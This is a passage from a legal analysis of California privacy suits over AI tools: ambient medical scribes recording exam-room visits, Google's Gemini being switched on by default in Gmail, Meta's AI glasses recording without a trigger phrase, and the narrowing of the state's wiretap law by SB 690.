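Sharp can offer the sentence as a record, made at the time, that Saucedo agreed. But the same note helps Saucedo prove that he was recorded, which may be difficult for Chamberlain, who is suing Granola over a hidden app. Sharp also allegedly apologised and acknowledged the recording when Saucedo contacted the clinic. If he can show that the sentence was added automatically, it will be poor evidence that he or any other patient consented, and Sharp may have to rely on what its doctors remember of particular visits.

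If the doctor asked for consent after starting the app, the audio might have proved it. But Sharp told Saucedo that Abridge kept the data for only 30 days after a visit. Saucedo asked Sharp and Abridge to delete the recording and any transcripts. Sharp said it couldn't do so promptly but offered to remove or change the note.

### Why confidentiality is easier to show

Saucedo accuses Sharp of recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, which Section 632 of CIPA forbids. Section 632 fits an exam room better than Section 631 because a doctor and patient talking face to face aren't sending messages that someone could read in transit. A video appointment would be different. Paul Hastings' *AI Transcription Tools* compares the medical suits with the call-centre cases, but the capability test matters less under Section 632, which covers parties to a conversation as well as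 outsiders.

Sharp would struggle to argue that a physical exam isn't confidential, an argument ConverseNow could at least make about a pizza order. Under the California Supreme Court's test, the patient needs a reasonable expectation that nobody is overhearing or recording, and the closed door and the doctor's duty of confidentiality both support that expectation. In the Otter case, the only plaintiff whose invasion-of-privacy claim survived was the one who described a call with a medical provider.

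A Washington State judge compared exam-room audio to handwritten notes when ruling that a patient had no right to a clinic's AI recording of a telehealth visit, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. Sharp might make the same comparison, since patients know that doctors keep notes, but it wouldn't help much in California. The Washington case was about who may have a copy of a recording, not who must agree to being recorded, and Section 632 applies to electronic devices, which excludes handwritten notes.

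A better argument for hospitals is that patients' expectations are changing. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that even mental health providers increasingly use AI to record visits. If patients come to assume that an AI scribe is recording, their conversations may no longer count as confidential under Section 632.

For now, though, some other hospitals have a policy of asking before they record. UC San Diego Health told Sisson that it gets written consent once a year, plus spoken consent at each visit from everyone in the room. Kaiser Permanente said that its staff should ask both patients and the people with them. It makes sense to ask companions too, because CIPA requires the consent of all parties to a conversation, and a husband who answers some of the doctor's questions is probably a party. Patients whose doctors usually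 ask have good reason to assume that they aren't being recorded when nobody asks.

Hospitals could also argue that a patient who saw the phone and kept talking gave implied consent. That might work if the doctor had explained what the phone was for. Without an explanation, a patient would not know from seeing a phone on a desk that it was recording.

### The claim about medical information

Saucedo's other main claim is that Sharp violated California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act (CMIA) by sending the recording to Abridge, whose employees could review it. The CMIA forbids healthcare providers to disclose a patient's medical information without authorisation, subject to exceptions, and requires them to handle records in a way that keeps them confidential.

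According to De Marco, the CMIA requires written authorisation, so a spoken "yes" may defeat the CIPA claim but not the CMIA claim. Abridge suggests that doctors tell patients they are using "a tool that records our conversation to help me write my clinical note", and ask whether that is okay. A patient who agrees has consented to the recording but hasn't signed anything, and the script doesn't mention that another company will receive the audio. UC San Diego's mix of written and spoken consent could satisfy both laws, depending on the form's wording.

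Sharp can reply that a hospital can't run without outside companies that handle its records. The CMIA's statement of purpose allows "certain reasonable and limited uses" of medical information. If a hospital may send a doctor's dictation to a typing service, it is hard to see why it may not send audio to software that only writes the note. Saucedo's allegation that Abridge's staff could open the files is a fairly weak answer, because the same would be true of the typists.

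He would have a stronger answer if Abridge used the visits for its own purposes. In 2020 the company said it had trained its models on 10,000 hours of conversations from "fully informed and consenting patients", with identifying details removed. Sisson could not determine whether it now trains on the visits that hospitals send it, and Abridge did not respond to his request for comment.

Abridge also says that it is "100% HIPAA-compliant", referring to the federal law on the privacy of health information. Complying with HIPAA is relevant to how safely Abridge stores the audio, but it doesn't mean that patients consented to being recorded, as CIPA requires. Sharp's privacy policy probably doesn't show that they agreed either. Abridge refers patients to their provider's privacy notice, and the one Sisson found on Sharp's website was dated 14 April 2003, 22 years before Sharp adopted the tool.

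The complaint estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. The CMIA allows $1,000 in nominal damages for a negligent release of medical information, without proof of harm. If 100,000 patients were each recorded once, they could seek $500 million under CIPA and another $100 million under the CMIA.

Approving the class could be difficult. The proposed class consists of Californians whose visits Sharp recorded without consent since 1 April 2025, so the court would have to decide who consented to determine who belongs to it. Patients' charts would normally show this, but Saucedo argues that the charts are unreliable.

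### Why the hospital is the defendant

The reported defendants are Sharp and its affiliated medical groups, not Abridge. A restaurant that uses a voice agent may have nobody on the line, but in an exam room the doctor takes part in the conversation and starts the recording. The doctor's participation would be a good defence under Section 631, but it doesn't protect Sharp under Section 632. The use of Abridge's servers for transcription also makes little difference, because the doctor's phone had already captured the conversation.

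If a customer doesn't record but lets a vendor listen, a plaintiff suing the customer must show that the vendor broke the law and that the customer aided or employed it to do so. A patient suing a hospital over a scribe doesn't have to show this. Abridge might still face an eavesdropping claim, though it could argue, like other vendors, that it only supplied a tool.

Sharp might argue that it told its doctors to ask for consent and that one of them forgot. But employers are generally responsible for what their employees do at work, and Saucedo's lawyers allege that Sharp "knew" it had no reliable procedure for getting consent. Even if the doctor forgot to ask, the recording wasn't accidental, because the doctor opened the recording app on purpose. A doctor who believed the receptionist had already obtained consent would have a more sympathetic case.

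Hospitals have a much better defence under the federal Wiretap Act, because the doctor's consent is normally enough. Patients can try the crime-tort exception, which requires a wrong separate from the recording itself. They have a more promising candidate than people in an ordinary meeting do, because disclosing medical information can be unlawful even if nobody records anything. But they must also show that the doctor recorded them in order to commit that wrong, and most doctors record just to get a note.

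In March 2026, John Chun, a federal judge in Washington State, rejected a similar theory in a suit over the clinic chain ZoomCare's use of Google Analytics on its booking website. According to Bloomberg Law's *ZoomCare Defeats Privacy Class Suit Over Use of Google Analytics* (2026), the plaintiff had not alleged enough to show that ZoomCare should lose its protection as a party for violating HIPAA. Chun also held that she couldn't sue the company for getting someone else to intercept her communications. Saucedo's reported claims are all under state law, so he doesn't face these obstacles.

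### The suits that followed

Farley and Saladrigas describe a second suit in a California state court, *Stewart v. Kurien*, which also alleges that an ambient AI tool recorded visits without consent and that the notes falsely stated that patients had been told and had agreed. It brings similar claims under CIPA and the CMIA, and for intrusion and emotional distress. A second complaint about false consent entries makes it less likely that Saucedo's note was a one-off mistake, but both are still only allegations.

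On 8 April 2026 three patients sued two larger health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, in federal court in San Francisco, again over Abridge. Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) claims violations of Section 632, the CMIA and the federal Wiretap Act, among other laws. It alleges that the health systems wanted to bill for more services as well as save doctors time. The plaintiffs say they did not receive "clear notice" of the recording, a more cautious claim than Saucedo's that he received none. The hospitals may therefore be able to point to a form or a sign, and the dispute would then be about whether it was clear enough.

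The case may not stay in federal court. The complaint relies on the Class Action Fairness Act, which requires at least one class member and one defendant to be from different states. The complaint may not meet that requirement, because it describes all three patients as Californians and all the defendants as California organisations. The federal wiretap claim is another basis for federal jurisdiction, but if the doctors' consent defeats it, the judge could leave the California claims to a state court. The ordinary-course exception, which ended the case about RingCentral and the dental clinics, is less likely to matter here, because a doctor and patient in the same room don't need a communications provider.

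Patients outside California have begun to sue too. In November 2026, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor’s office* (O’Brien, 2026) reported a proposed class action in Pittsburgh under Pennsylvania's wiretap law. It concerns Abridge and Allegheny Health Network, a hospital group whose parent, Highmark Health, also sells health insurance. When Highmark adopted Abridge's tool, Abridge (2025) said the two companies were also working on prior authorisation, an insurer's approval of a treatment in advance, "at the point of conversation". Patients who agree to let software take notes may not have agreed to let it help with insurance decisions.

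Later that month a parent sued Dayton Children's Hospital in federal court, alleging that it recorded children's visits and let Abridge use the recordings to improve its products. The parent, whose two children received care there, including mental health services, also says that nobody mentioned the tool. Ohio, unlike California, generally requires only one party's consent to a recording, which may be why the suit focuses so heavily on AI training. The hospital told Van Alstin that it "strongly" disputes the allegations (*Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). Van Alstin writes that the case has class-action status, but it is probably still a proposed class action, since a judge is unlikely to have approved a class so soon.

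Sharp has declined to discuss Saucedo's allegations, and MemorialCare declined to comment on the suit against it, according to Developments Today's *A fast-growing clinical AI tool faces a legal test*. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* reported that Saucedo's case was still open in April 2026. As of early December, no ruling had been reported in his case, *Stewart*, or any of the later suits over Abridge.

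## Assistants built into email, meetings and glasses

On 7 July 2026, Judge Noel Wise of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed *Thele v. Google* because the plaintiffs had not alleged a concrete harm. They alleged that Google had turned on Gemini, its AI assistant, in their email, chats and video calls without asking, but they could not identify any message it had read. They had no record like the medical chart from which Saucedo learned that his doctor had recorded him.

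### A setting that was already on

Thomas Thele sued Google in 2025 over "smart features", a setting that lets Gemini work inside Gmail, Google Chat and Google Meet, for example by summarising a long email. According to the complaint, users once had to opt in, but Google later turned the setting on by default. Thele says that he never turned it on and that Google didn't tell him about the change. California Insider's *Google Sued for Allegedly Using Gemini AI Tool to Track Users’ Private Communications* reports his allegation that users have to search their privacy settings to switch off something they never agreed to.

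Under the setting's wording, a user who turns it on agrees to let Google use "Workspace content and activity" across Gmail and its other products. If Google turned it on for people, as Thele alleges, it is no better evidence of their consent than the sentence in Saucedo's chart.

Google's *Here’s how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (April 2026) doesn't discuss the default. In it, Google says that it doesn't train its "foundational" AI models on personal emails, and that Gemini in Gmail processes only what a user asks it to and retains none of the data. If that is accurate, Gemini may never have read anything in the inbox of a user who ignored it.

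The promise about training is narrower than it appears because, according to CPO Magazine, Google has also said that people's interactions with Gemini in personal accounts can become training data. The magazine adds that Google anonymises these interactions, but that it is unclear how much of an email they might include. If a tenant asks Gemini what her landlord wrote about the deposit, for example, the answer may repeat the landlord's words even though the landlord never agreed to this.

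### Three products, several laws

Farley and Saladrigas list claims under CIPA, California's computer-access statute and the federal Stored Communications Act, which forbids unauthorised access to stored messages. The plaintiffs also sued for intrusion upon seclusion and for violating the state constitution's right to privacy. Thele proposed to represent everyone in the United States whose private communications Gemini had tracked after Google turned the setting on, a class that National Law Review called potentially massive.

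These laws fit some of the three products better than others. If Gemini transcribes a Meet call as people speak, the claim resembles the one against Otter. Section 631 requires that a message be intercepted in transit, but an email has usually reached the inbox by the time anyone asks for a summary, so it may not qualify. Section 632 doesn't have that requirement, but it covers only confidential communications, and courts presume that emails and chats aren't confidential.

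The Stored Communications Act, which seems a better fit for an inbox, exempts access authorised by the company that provides the message service, which for Gmail is Google. The plaintiffs' wiretap theory may therefore be weakest for email, which probably holds more of their private information than the other two products.

Wise did not need to resolve any of this, because she dismissed the case for lack of standing.

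### No message to point to

Google asked Wise to dismiss the suit in January 2026. *Google Moves To Toss Privacy Suit Alleging AI Spying* (Clough, 2026) reports that Google argued the plaintiffs had not alleged any access to their data or any harm. By then the suit had two plaintiffs, who had amended the complaint once, before Wise ruled on it.

The complaint listed the kinds of information Gemini could have found, including financial and medical records, political and religious affiliations, and the identities of family members. According to Wen, a lawyer who analysed the order for the blog Inside Class Actions, Wise wrote that the plaintiffs had not said which of their data, if any, Gemini had "actually accessed or used", and that it was not enough to say Gemini "could be used to track their data".

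Wise said the plaintiffs had not, for example, noticed Gemini using their data through "targeted advertisements, personalized suggestions, or other changes in their services", according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026).

One could object that this rewards a company for hiding what it does. Software can read a person's message without leaving any sign they would see, and the records that would show whether it did are on Google's servers. Plaintiffs normally get such records only after a judge has let the case proceed.

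An email assistant produces things people can see, such as summaries and suggested replies, so the objection is weaker here than it would be against a hidden scanner. A user who found a summary she hadn't requested above a message from her doctor could say which email Gemini had read and roughly when. It seems fair to expect at least one such example from people who want to represent users nationwide.

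Wise's ruling is also consistent with the other decisions on standing. Lisota could say that she had called a clinic whose phone system transcribed calls, and the Otter plaintiffs could point to meetings that the bot had recorded. But if Gemini reads email only on request, a setting that allows it to do so doesn't support the inference that it read any particular message.

Plaintiffs who name the data collected can still lose. In April 2026, another judge in the same district dismissed a suit over tracking software on a news website. The plaintiffs could show what the software had collected, mainly internet addresses, locations and browser types, but not a concrete injury. Inside Class Actions' *Another Court Dismisses Website Privacy Suit for Lack of Article III Standing* (2026) places that decision in a line of cases following *Popa v. Microsoft*, a Ninth Circuit ruling that binds both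 judges. Few people would dispute that Thele's medical emails are private, but he couldn't say that Gemini had read them.

### "Turn it off"

The plaintiffs also wanted an injunction, a court order that would make Google change its conduct. To get one, they needed to face a "real or immediate threat" of future harm; past injury alone was not enough. Wise held that they faced no such threat because they could "eliminate any risk of future harm" by disabling the feature.

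Disabling smart features is a sensible answer for someone worried about her own inbox, but it doesn't work as well for the people who write to her. If she disables them and then emails her brother, the setting may still be on in his account, and she can't change it. Someone who uses another email service is in the same position, much like the guests in a meeting that a stranger's notetaker records.

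CIPA's all-party consent rule is meant to protect everyone in a conversation, so a plaintiff who had turned the features off but kept writing to Gmail users might have a better claim to an injunction. She would still need some reason to think that Gemini was processing her messages in the recipients' accounts, and she would be even less likely than the recipients to see a summary of them.

### Two meanings of "could"

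In *Ambriz*, the call-centre case, Google lost because it was able to use callers' conversations for its own purposes. This capability test, which Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) describes as a way of "determining third-party status", concerns the vendor's relationship to its customer. *Thele*, from the same federal district, was decided on standing, which concerns what happened to the plaintiff. Google won that case because the plaintiffs said only that Gemini *could* read their messages.

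Suppose Larkline, the imaginary company that transcribes calls for a pharmacy chain, has a contract that allows it to train its models on the calls, and each branch decides whether to switch the transcription on.

Ana phones a branch to ask about her prescription. The pharmacist later reads her a line from Larkline's transcript, so she knows Larkline captured the call. She probably has standing, because a company she had never heard of listened to a private conversation. The capability test helps her under Section 631 because Larkline's contract allows it to train on her call, so she doesn't have to show that it did.

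Ben phones another branch. He knows the chain has bought Larkline's software, but he doesn't know whether that branch has switched it on. Larkline has the same contract and the same ability to use whatever it receives, so it would be just as much an outsider to this call. But Ben can't plausibly allege that Larkline received the call, so under the reasoning in Wise, a federal court would dismiss his case before reaching the capability test.

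The uncertainty for Ana is what Larkline will do with a conversation it already has, whereas for Ben it is whether Larkline has the conversation at all. Thele was in Ben's position, while the callers in *Ambriz* were in Ana's, because they alleged that Google's software had transcribed and analysed their calls.

Wen thinks the principle in *Thele* could apply broadly, and summarizes it as a rule that plaintiffs must allege what an AI tool "actually did". That is right for standing, but a vendor that quoted the rule to defeat the capability test would be applying it too broadly, because Wise was not deciding who counts as a third party.

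### The second attempt

The dismissal wasn't final, as Law360's headline indicates (*Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*). Wise gave the plaintiffs 21 days to amend, and MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported their new complaint on 18 August. The complaint accuses Google of secretly enabling Gemini to scan emails, messages and video chats, and of turning the feature on by default while presenting it as opt-in.

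The contrast between what Google told users and what it allegedly did could help the plaintiffs argue that they didn't consent, because people who believe a feature is off have no reason to look for a way to turn it off. But the plaintiffs still need to connect Gemini to at least one of their own messages or calls, which is the fact that Wise found missing.

Users who asked Gemini to summarise an email can easily show that it read the email, but they may have the weakest claims because they requested the summary. Someone who never used Gemini has a much better argument that he didn't consent, but probably much less evidence that it read his email. The most useful plaintiff would be someone who received a summary or suggestion without asking for one, or a participant in a Meet call that someone else had Gemini transcribe.

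Google could also argue that account holders agreed to its terms when they signed up, a defence that defeated a Messenger user's suit against Meta. Whether it worked for Google would depend on what its terms said about Gemini and when users accepted them.

If the amended complaint also fails on standing, the plaintiffs could take their California claims to state court, where Bleicher and Landis note that standing requirements can be less strict. Google might be able to move a class action of that size back to federal court, but it would have just argued that these plaintiffs couldn't sue there, and the judge would probably return the case. As of early December 2026, no ruling on the amended complaint had been reported.

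### Glasses that record without being asked

In October 2026, an owner of Meta's AI glasses filed a proposed class action in federal court in California, alleging that the glasses recorded several of his conversations although he hadn't said the trigger words, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*. He starts from a stronger position on standing than Thele because, unlike Thele, he says that the device captured his own conversations.

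Meta's glasses look like ordinary spectacles but contain cameras and microphones. According to the complaint in *Stearns v. Meta, Samasource and Luxottica* (2026), a wearer starts recording by saying "Hey Meta" or pressing a button on the frame. To hear the phrase, a voice-controlled device has to keep its microphone on and check incoming sound for a match. A similar sound can set it off, so an unwanted recording doesn't necessarily mean that anyone at Meta chose to listen. Meta could also suggest that the wearer pressed the button by accident.

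Earlier suits over the glasses mostly concerned what happened to recordings after they were made. Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu sued Meta on 4 March 2026, after a report that contractors labeling images for AI training had seen users undressing and users' credit card numbers. Fortune (2026) describes a pair left on a bedside table that captured the owner's partner without the partner's consent. Meta said it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with Meta AI, as its privacy policy states, and that it filters the data first.

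A week later Peter Canady brought a similar suit under federal and state wiretap laws. He alleged that Meta promised users control over their videos but sent the videos to contract workers in Kenya (Bloomberg Law, *Meta, Luxottica Again Sued Over AI Smart Glasses Video Sharing*, 2026). In September another plaintiff alleged that Meta had used footage as training data without adequately disclosing how it handled the recordings (Hong, 2026).

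In those cases Meta can argue that the wearer chose to record and that its policy disclosed the rest. That argument is much weaker if the wearer never gave a command. It is even weaker against the person the wearer was talking to, who may have no Meta account and may not have known that the glasses could record. Section 632 covers face-to-face conversations, so that person could have a claim if the conversation took place in California and was confidential.

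Users of Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa have also sued over accidental activation. The October suit is closer to those cases than to the earlier suits over Meta's glasses, because it is about whether the device should have been recording at all.

The glasses' owner will probably have the most trouble proving intent. ConverseNow plainly meant to process the calls it answered, whereas a recording triggered by a misheard phrase looks like the sort of accident wiretap law excludes. His argument would be stronger if he could show that Meta knew its glasses activated by mistake and kept the recordings anyway. As of early December 2026, no ruling in his case had been reported.

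## California's 2026 change to its wiretap law, and what it left alone

On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 690, which ends private suits under CIPA over software that logs addressing data on websites and apps. People can still sue over recorded or intercepted conversations. An earlier version of the bill would have exempted many companies from those claims too, and might have ended some of the AI suits.

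### The website suits behind the bill

Section 638.51 of CIPA forbids anyone to install or use a "pen register" or a "trap and trace device" without a court order, with some exceptions for communications providers. These devices log addressing data about outgoing or incoming communications, such as the phone numbers dialled, but not what people say.

The Legislature added the section in 2015 to guide police and judges. Plaintiffs' lawyers later argued that website tracking software is a pen register because it logs each visitor's IP address, which identifies an internet connection. Such a claim is easy to make because a plaintiff can visit a site, find a tracker and ask for $5,000 without having to show that anyone read a message.

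Gytahnna Loffgren, whose family runs a small solar panel company, told CalMatters (2026) that she opened her mail in May and found that the company was being sued for over $35,000 because of its website. The Alliance for Legal Fairness, the bill's sponsor, described a Los Angeles lawyer who had targeted about 40 plumbing and heating companies around Sacramento. The plaintiff in every case was another lawyer, and neither lawyer had been a customer.

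Senator Anna Caballero, a Democrat from Merced, introduced the bill in February 2025. According to Troutman's *SB 690 Amended* (2026), she told a hearing in July 2026 that the number of suits she knew of under Section 638.51 had grown from about 600 at the start to more than 4,000, many of them from four law firms. Her totals match the Alliance's for all CIPA suits. Both sets of figures come from supporters of the bill, so they are better evidence of a large increase than of its exact size.

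Lawyers also disagree about how much of the litigation rests on Section 638.51, the pen-register provision. Troutman reports an estimate of about two-thirds of active privacy suits, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection likewise said that pen-register claims made up most of the recent surge. National Law Review's *SENATE BILL 690 AMENDED* (2026), however, says the "overwhelming majority" of website suits use Sections 631 and 632. Part of the disagreement may come from complaints that rely on several sections at once.

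Courts haven't settled whether Section 638.51 covers websites. Most federal judges in California have let claims involving websites proceed, while most state trial judges have dismissed them. In August 2026 a state appeals court issued a tentative ruling in *Variety Media v. Superior Court*. According to Fenwick (2026), the court would reject the argument that the section covers only telephones, but would hold that collecting an IP address isn't enough by itself to violate it.

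### The exemption in the 2025 version

The bill the Senate passed 35 to 0 in June 2025 covered much more than pen registers. It would also have exempted anything done for a "commercial business purpose" from Sections 631, 632 and 632.7, removing both criminal penalties and private suits.

The bill took its definition of "commercial business purpose" from the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), a 2018 law that lets people opt out of the sale of their personal information but doesn't let them sue over tracking. A company would have had such a purpose if it processed personal information for one of the CCPA's "business purposes", or if the CCPA gave people a right to opt out of the processing.

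Supporters talked mainly about websites, but the exemption wasn't limited to websites. The Assembly committee warned that it could apply to "any recordings and interceptions" of confidential communications that had a commercial purpose. The committee also pointed out that a right to opt out has little use if people haven't been told what they could opt out of. A coalition of opponents said companies could spy on people under the exemption simply to train AI.

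The Assembly put off its decision for a year. At a hearing in July 2025, Schultz, the chair of another committee, called the lawsuits an "abuse of process" but worried about expanding surveillance, according to the National Law Review. In July 2026 Caballero agreed to drop the exemption and limit the bill to Section 638.51. The narrower bill then passed both houses with no votes against it.

### What the signed law does

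The final text is almost word for word what the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out in July. From 1 January 2027, only the state's Attorney General can sue a private company under Section 638.51 over conduct on a website or app.

The conduct remains illegal. WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) warns businesses not to read the law too broadly, because a future Attorney General may enforce the section more actively. The Alliance says the Attorney General's office has never used CIPA against online activity, so the risk to companies looks small for now.

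The law also applies to pending claims in any suit filed on or after 1 January 2025, two years before it takes effect. Caballero defended this by saying law firms had seen the bill coming and filed a flurry of suits "to get in before the deadline". Her explanation fits the cut-off, which falls about seven weeks before she introduced the bill. Oddly, though, a pen-register claim filed in December 2024 can continue while an identical one filed a month later can't. The committee thought someone might challenge the rule as unconstitutional, so it added a clause to keep the rest of the law in force if a court strikes the rule down.

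A few AI companies may benefit. PPC Land (2026) describes a suit filed in May 2026 alleging that OpenAI's ChatGPT website passed the topics of users' conversations to Meta and Google through tracking tools. The complaint reportedly relies on both Section 631 and Section 638.51. The new law would end the private claim under Section 638.51 but leave the Section 631 claim, which concerns what users wrote.

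| | 2025 version | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 631, 632 and 632.7 | Exempt if done for a commercial business purpose | No change |
| Section 638.51 | Exempt if done for a commercial business purpose | Only the Attorney General can sue over websites and apps |
| Pending suits | Not covered in the version the Senate passed | Covers Section 638.51 claims in suits filed since 1 January 2025 |

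### Two AI suits under both versions

The signed law does not affect Thompson's suit against SoundHound over her call to Chipotle or Chamberlain's suit against Granola over a meeting. Both women bring CIPA claims under Sections 631 and 632, and Thompson also brings one under Section 632.7. These claims concern software that captured their speech, not their addressing data. Both can still seek $5,000 per violation.

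The 2025 version could have given SoundHound a strong defence. The CCPA's business purposes include "providing customer service, processing or fulfilling orders and transactions", and processing payments, on behalf of another business, which is roughly what a restaurant's voice agent does. If a judge had agreed that these purposes covered SoundHound's work, it wouldn't have mattered under CIPA whether SoundHound was an outsider to the call or whether the recording notice gave Thompson enough information.

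Training is harder to fit into the exemption. The CCPA's list includes both research to develop technology and improvements to a service that "the business" owns or controls. SoundHound could argue it was a business improving its own product. Thompson could reply that the business she called was Chipotle, which doesn't own SoundHound's speech recognition. She could also point out that the CCPA requires a use to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the reason for collecting the information, or to another purpose that fits the context. It is debatable whether training a model fits the context of ordering food, and a judge might have wanted evidence before deciding.

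SoundHound might not have needed to win that argument. If taking the order was exempt, SoundHound could say it had obtained the call lawfully, so Section 631's ban on using intercepted conversations didn't apply to its later use of the recording.

Granola's position would have been less secure. The CCPA's list doesn't mention taking notes, but it includes storage, analysis and "similar services" for a business, which might cover an app an employee uses at work. Training would fit more easily than it does for SoundHound, because Granola would be improving its own app. But Chamberlain says she had no idea the app was running, which would help her argue that using her words for training didn't fit the context in which she spoke.

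Chamberlain might also have had an argument that Thompson lacked, because the CCPA protects California residents and she lives in Florida. If her words weren't "personal information" under the CCPA, the exemption wouldn't have covered them. California's wiretap law would then have protected a Floridian better than a Californian in the same meeting, and a judge might have tried hard to avoid that result.

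Company size could also have mattered. Stransky and Sandell (2025), in *Privacy Bill Must Be Amended To Protect Small Businesses*, supported the bill but warned that a judge might let only companies covered by the CCPA use the exemption. The CCPA mainly covers companies that have more than $26.625 million in annual revenue, trade in the information of at least 100,000 Californians or households, or make at least half their revenue from selling such information. Under that reading, Chipotle would almost certainly have qualified, while a young company like Granola might not have. A family plumbing business would probably have had no protection, although the campaign's publicity focused on businesses like that.

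Some claims would have survived even a broad reading. Chamberlain also sues under the federal Wiretap Act, which California can't amend, and Thompson has a separate claim for intrusion upon seclusion. The version the Senate passed didn't apply to pending suits, so Taylor's case against ConverseNow, filed in January 2025, would probably have continued. In its *SB 690 Support Letter*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for the bill to cover pending suits too.

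### The dispute over private suits

The businesses' complaint about abuse is convincing for pen-register claims. Even the Assembly committee, which thought the exemption too broad, called the section "a poster child for abusive lawsuits". A small company that receives a demand for $35,000 may settle even if it did nothing wrong, because a lawyer would cost more.

The argument is weaker for conversations. Someone who sues over an IP address may have visited the site in order to sue, and has lost very little. Saucedo says his doctor's office recorded a physical exam. The committee drew a similar distinction, saying that cases under Sections 631 and 632 often involve "highly offensive intrusions", though it added that people can abuse those sections too.

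Businesses also say that the CCPA already governs how they use personal information, and that asking for consent every time would only teach people to click "I agree". This argument is reasonable for websites, where a person can at least find a link to opt out. It is weaker for phone calls and meetings, because a caller sees no link and a guest may not know there is anything to opt out of. Individuals also have to rely on state officials to act if a company ignores the CCPA's rules.

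Some judges want the Legislature to rewrite the law. In *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center*, a 2025 website case, Judge Chhabria called CIPA's language a mess and said it was often "borderline impossible" to tell whether online conduct fell within the statute. In July 2025, Judge Bybee of the Ninth Circuit noted in *Gutierrez v. Converse* that the Legislature had updated other parts of CIPA for mobile phones and websites but not Section 631, and wrote that "[i]t is not our job to do it for them."

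Both judges were writing about the internet. A phone call to a restaurant is much closer to what the Legislature had in mind in 1967, so their criticism counts less against Thompson's suit than against a suit over a web page. Their request for clearer wording also leaves open whether lawmakers should make the law narrower. The signed law changes who may sue under Section 638.51 but doesn't clarify the wording of Section 631.

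Consumer advocates think the bill served large technology companies that used small ones as a front. Matt Schwartz of Consumer Reports told CalMatters that large companies "use smaller organizations as the mouthpiece". The Alliance's founder, Andrew Kingman, is also general counsel of a coalition whose backers include Amazon, Meta and Google. The Alliance spent more than $234,000 lobbying for the bill in two quarters of 2026. Kingman declined to comment on the record about whether the Alliance acts for the technology industry.

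Some companies with an interest in the AI suits also backed the bill. CalMatters names Chipotle among the large companies that lobbied in Sacramento while the bill was pending. The Assembly committee's list of supporters includes Dialpad, which faces a suit over T-Mobile's customer service calls, and Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises businesses about such cases. The list dates from when the bill still contained the broad exemption.

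The advocates' criticism fits the 2025 version better than the law that passed. The signed law helps Meta against private pen-register claims, as it does any other business with a website. Some advocates feared for the jury verdict against Meta over the Flo app, but that verdict rests on Section 632, which the law does not change. Two groups, Ultraviolet and the Tech Oversight Project, dropped their opposition after Caballero narrowed the bill. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agreed that the changes had narrowed it "considerably" but still disliked taking away anyone's right to sue. She also worried that supporters would later push for more.

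### What may come next

In his signing message, Newsom said that CIPA contains other old provisions "also susceptible to abuse by overly aggressive litigants" and asked the Legislature to revisit them. In *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*, Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026) call this "clearly a reference" to Section 631. Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits* describes the request as concerning further website-tracking claims. A bill limited to websites might not help SoundHound much, but one that revived the commercial exemption could help it a great deal.

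Caballero's office told CalMatters that the Legislature would probably need to return to the subject, and Kingman said his coalition would seek changes to the wiretapping provisions. Any changes will require a new bill, because the 2025–26 session is over and the next one opens on 7 December 2026. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor would decide whether to sign it.

In the meantime, the law may push more plaintiffs towards the sections used in the AI cases. Pan and colleagues report that law firms are already replacing pen-register claims with claims under Section 631 and the federal Wiretap Act. They note that Section 631 is harder to use against a website. It is easier to use against a product that transcribes speech live, so lawyers who can no longer sue over IP addresses have a reason to consider suing over voice agents and notetakers.
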